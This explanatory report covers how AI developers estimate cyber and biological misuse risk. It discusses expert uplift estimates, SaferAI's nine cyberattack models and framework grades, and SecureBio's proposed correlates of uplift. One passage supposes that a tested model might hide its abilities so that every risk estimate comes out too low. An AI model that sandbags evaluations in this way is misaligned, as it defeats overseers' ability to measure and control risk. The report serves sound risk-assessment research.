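Overall, the experts thought the leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. They thought a model that could solve the whole benchmark would raise it to 40–65%.

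The groups agreed about the easiest exercise and disagreed more as the exercises got harder. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve the harder exercises would help them a lot. Group B thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, while real malware development involves many connected problems, and that few criminals know how to use a language model well. This is a small example of the report's central dispute, because both groups saw the same capability evidence but disagreed about what attackers could do with it.

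The estimates come from too few people to show which view is more common among experts. Members of each group also heard one another's reasons after every exercise, so their later answers weren't independent. Some participants felt drawn to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Longer exercises also aren't always harder. Group A's average dipped at the third exercise, which one member thought was more tedious than creative.

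The disagreement about this one step has a limited effect on the overall risk. Group A's highest average multiplies the chance of success by 2.9 and Group B's by 1.5, so the two risk estimates would differ by a factor of about two. A probability that starts at 25% can at most quadruple, a limit that doesn't apply to the number of attackers.

The researchers concluded that building more hacking puzzles wouldn't settle the question. They recommended tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift trials, and studies of why experts disagree about what a test measures.

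### Nine models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues estimated that the AI of the time increased expected damage in seven of the nine cyberattack models that SaferAI published in December 2025. They represented that AI by scores of 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. An AI able to solve both benchmarks would increase expected damage considerably more.

The largest increase from existing AI was in phishing by amateurs. AI can research victims and write personalised emails to them, but neither benchmark tests deception. The phishing estimate therefore depends on the possibly wrong assumption that a model's hacking ability predicts its ability to deceive.

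AI appeared to reduce the damage in the two exceptions, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. According to the simulated experts, unreliable AI tools could hinder skilled attackers, but part of the reduction seems to come from how the experts expressed uncertainty. Their ranges were often narrower than the baseline's, which can lower an average even when the most likely value rises.

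SaferAI calculates the average for a quantity by adding the lowest value, four times the most likely value, and the highest value, then dividing by six. Suppose the baseline damage is most likely $10 million but could be anywhere from $2 million to $100 million. The average is about $24 million. If an expert then estimates that the damage with AI is most likely $12 million, with a range of $8 million to $16 million, the average is $12 million. AI appears to halve the damage, even though the expert raised the most likely figure, because the highest value fell so much. The two reductions are therefore weak evidence that AI doesn't help these attackers, and "seven out of nine" is only a rough count.

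SaferAI used simulated experts because human ones were scarce. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For one ransomware model, each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of ability, then revise the answers after a discussion. For the other eight models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five different specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

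On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of the number of attackers, the attempts attackers make and the damage they do were as much as 70% lower. The simulated experts also sometimes estimated less added risk from a more capable AI, which makes little sense because it could do everything the weaker one could. Murray and colleagues still think the models can help set priorities, but not with decisions that depend on the exact numbers.

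The models also don't provide a key control indicator. They assume that every attacker has full access to the AI, so a developer can't use them to work out how good its safeguards need to be. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards, which would fill this gap. The nine scenarios are also too narrow to add up to a total that a developer could compare with its overall risk tolerance.

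A mistake in the test scores would affect all nine models. If testers got less out of an AI model than attackers could, or the model hid its ability, every risk estimate would be too low. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility would matter more than any other uncertainty if they modelled it.

The estimates are probably out of date too. AI models that can take over a hardened company network are very likely too capable for Cybench to measure, and perhaps for BountyBench. The estimates for an AI that solves both benchmarks may now be the relevant ones, but they can't distinguish between two models with full marks. Someone would have to choose a harder test and ask the experts again.

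Other methods ask for less precise guesses. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) sort probabilities and harms into broad bands, so experts only have to agree on the right band. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) use records of more than 12,000 real incidents to find the most expensive steps in an attack, then measure how much AI lowers their cost. Starting from incidents reveals more about what attackers do. But to get from cheaper attacks to a yearly amount of damage, a developer would still have to estimate how many more attacks there would be.

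### How developers' frameworks compare

Campos and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance in terms of probability and severity. SaferAI later graded the safety frameworks of 12 developers in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The median score was 18% overall and 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part that covers tolerances and indicators. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%.

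SaferAI based the 65 criteria on its own framework, so a low score mainly shows that a developer hasn't adopted practices SaferAI recommends. A developer could disagree with SaferAI's method and still manage risk well. The graders assessed written commitments, and a developer's practice may be better or worse than its documents.

Every developer scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and their documents often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. This finding depends less than the others on accepting SaferAI's whole framework, because such terms make it hard for anyone to check whether a developer has stayed within its limits.

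Lack of effort may not be the only reason for the low scores. A developer that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis. Companies can copy governance from other industries, but SaferAI suggests that they may need methods for risk analysis that researchers are still developing.

### Measuring the link from score to risk

The weakest step in SaferAI's method is having experts guess how a score changes each factor. Researchers could replace some of those guesses with measurements.

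SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* ranks evidence about biological risk from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, tests of the model, real-world uplift trials, and actual attacks or near misses. SecureBio expects the first offenders to be people who were already almost able to carry out an attack, so even after an attack, investigators might struggle to show that AI made the difference.

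A benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, while a large enough uplift trial costs millions. SecureBio therefore proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", test results that predict how much a model would help people in a laboratory. The idea comes from vaccine research, where scientists use easily measured signs of immunity to predict whether a vaccine will protect people.

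To find such test results, researchers would record how participants in a trial used AI and where they went wrong. If a model failed to warn them about a common mistake, the researchers would look for a benchmark question about that mistake, or write one. They would then check whether models that answer it correctly also help people avoid the mistake in the laboratory. If so, testers could use the question on every new model before its release.

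SecureBio develops biology benchmarks, so it has an interest in showing that they are useful. But under its proposal, developers would have good reason to stop relying on a benchmark if models that scored higher on it didn't help people more in trials.

The main obstacle is the small number of trials. SecureBio considers only Active Site's large enough, and expects researchers to manage perhaps one a year. One trial gives a single point on the curve that links scores to uplift, and a second of the same size might not add much. Active Site estimated that AI raised novices' success rate on a typical task 1.4-fold. Suppose an equally imprecise trial of newer models estimated that AI doubled it. The newer models would appear to help about 1.4 times as much as the old ones, but the range would run from about 0.6 to 3.5. Researchers couldn't be confident that the newer models helped more, let alone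 tell which benchmark had predicted it.

Developers also release new models faster than anyone can run trials. This is a bigger problem for reassuring results than for worrying ones. A reader commenting on SecureBio's post points out that if one model gives people real uplift, its more capable successors presumably do too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards hold. A trial that finds no uplift is much weaker evidence about the next model.

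A test that predicts uplift for novices may also not predict it for trained biologists, so someone worried mainly about the biologists could reasonably dismiss the result. The comparison with vaccines is limited too, because vaccine researchers can check their signs of immunity against actual illness, whereas success in a laboratory trial is only a stand-in for success in an attack.

For cyberattacks, researchers can also check predictions against events. SaferAI plans to publish predictions before uplift trials begin and compare them with the results. One of its ransomware models already predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each gang will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal a victim's files. The increase should be large enough for companies that track ransomware to notice.

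Even that would be hard to interpret. Murray and colleagues note that Cl0p, a ransomware group known for both encrypting and stealing files, now increasingly just steals them. If other gangs did the same, the predicted type of attack could become rarer even as AI made gangs more productive. AI models and criminal tactics change at the same time, so analysts would have trouble separating their effects.

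### Indicators for intent and attempts

SaferAI's method includes the numbers of attackers and attempts, but its experts estimate both from test scores. A developer could also track them directly. Campos and colleagues recommend monitoring signs of risk outside the company, such as growing use of language models for cybercrime. For cyberattacks, a developer could track the number of active ransomware gangs and the share of attacks that involve AI. For biological attacks, it could track serious requests for help per million users, suspicious DNA orders and plots that police discover.

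A change in these figures could change a threshold without any new capability test. If the number of gangs in the ransomware example doubled for reasons unrelated to AI, the damage AI adds would also double at every score. The highest score the developer could accept without safeguards would fall from about 47% to about 40%, and the safeguards for a model that scores 60% would have to stop three-quarters of attackers instead of half.

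The data would be patchy because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations. As with Anthropic's misuse report, an increase in suspicious requests might only mean that the developer was searching harder, while a decrease might mean that attackers had moved to an open-weight model.

Cyberattacks are frequent enough for these indicators to show a change within months. For biological attacks, the count of discovered attempts might usually be zero. If three people a year made serious attempts and the authorities discovered 10% of attempts, they would have a 74% chance of finding none in a given year. With 30 attempts a year, the chance would be only 5%. A year without discoveries would therefore be good evidence against 30 attempts but weak evidence against three, and even three could matter if an AI model made success likely. A developer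 could reasonably strengthen its safeguards when the count rises without weakening them when it is zero.
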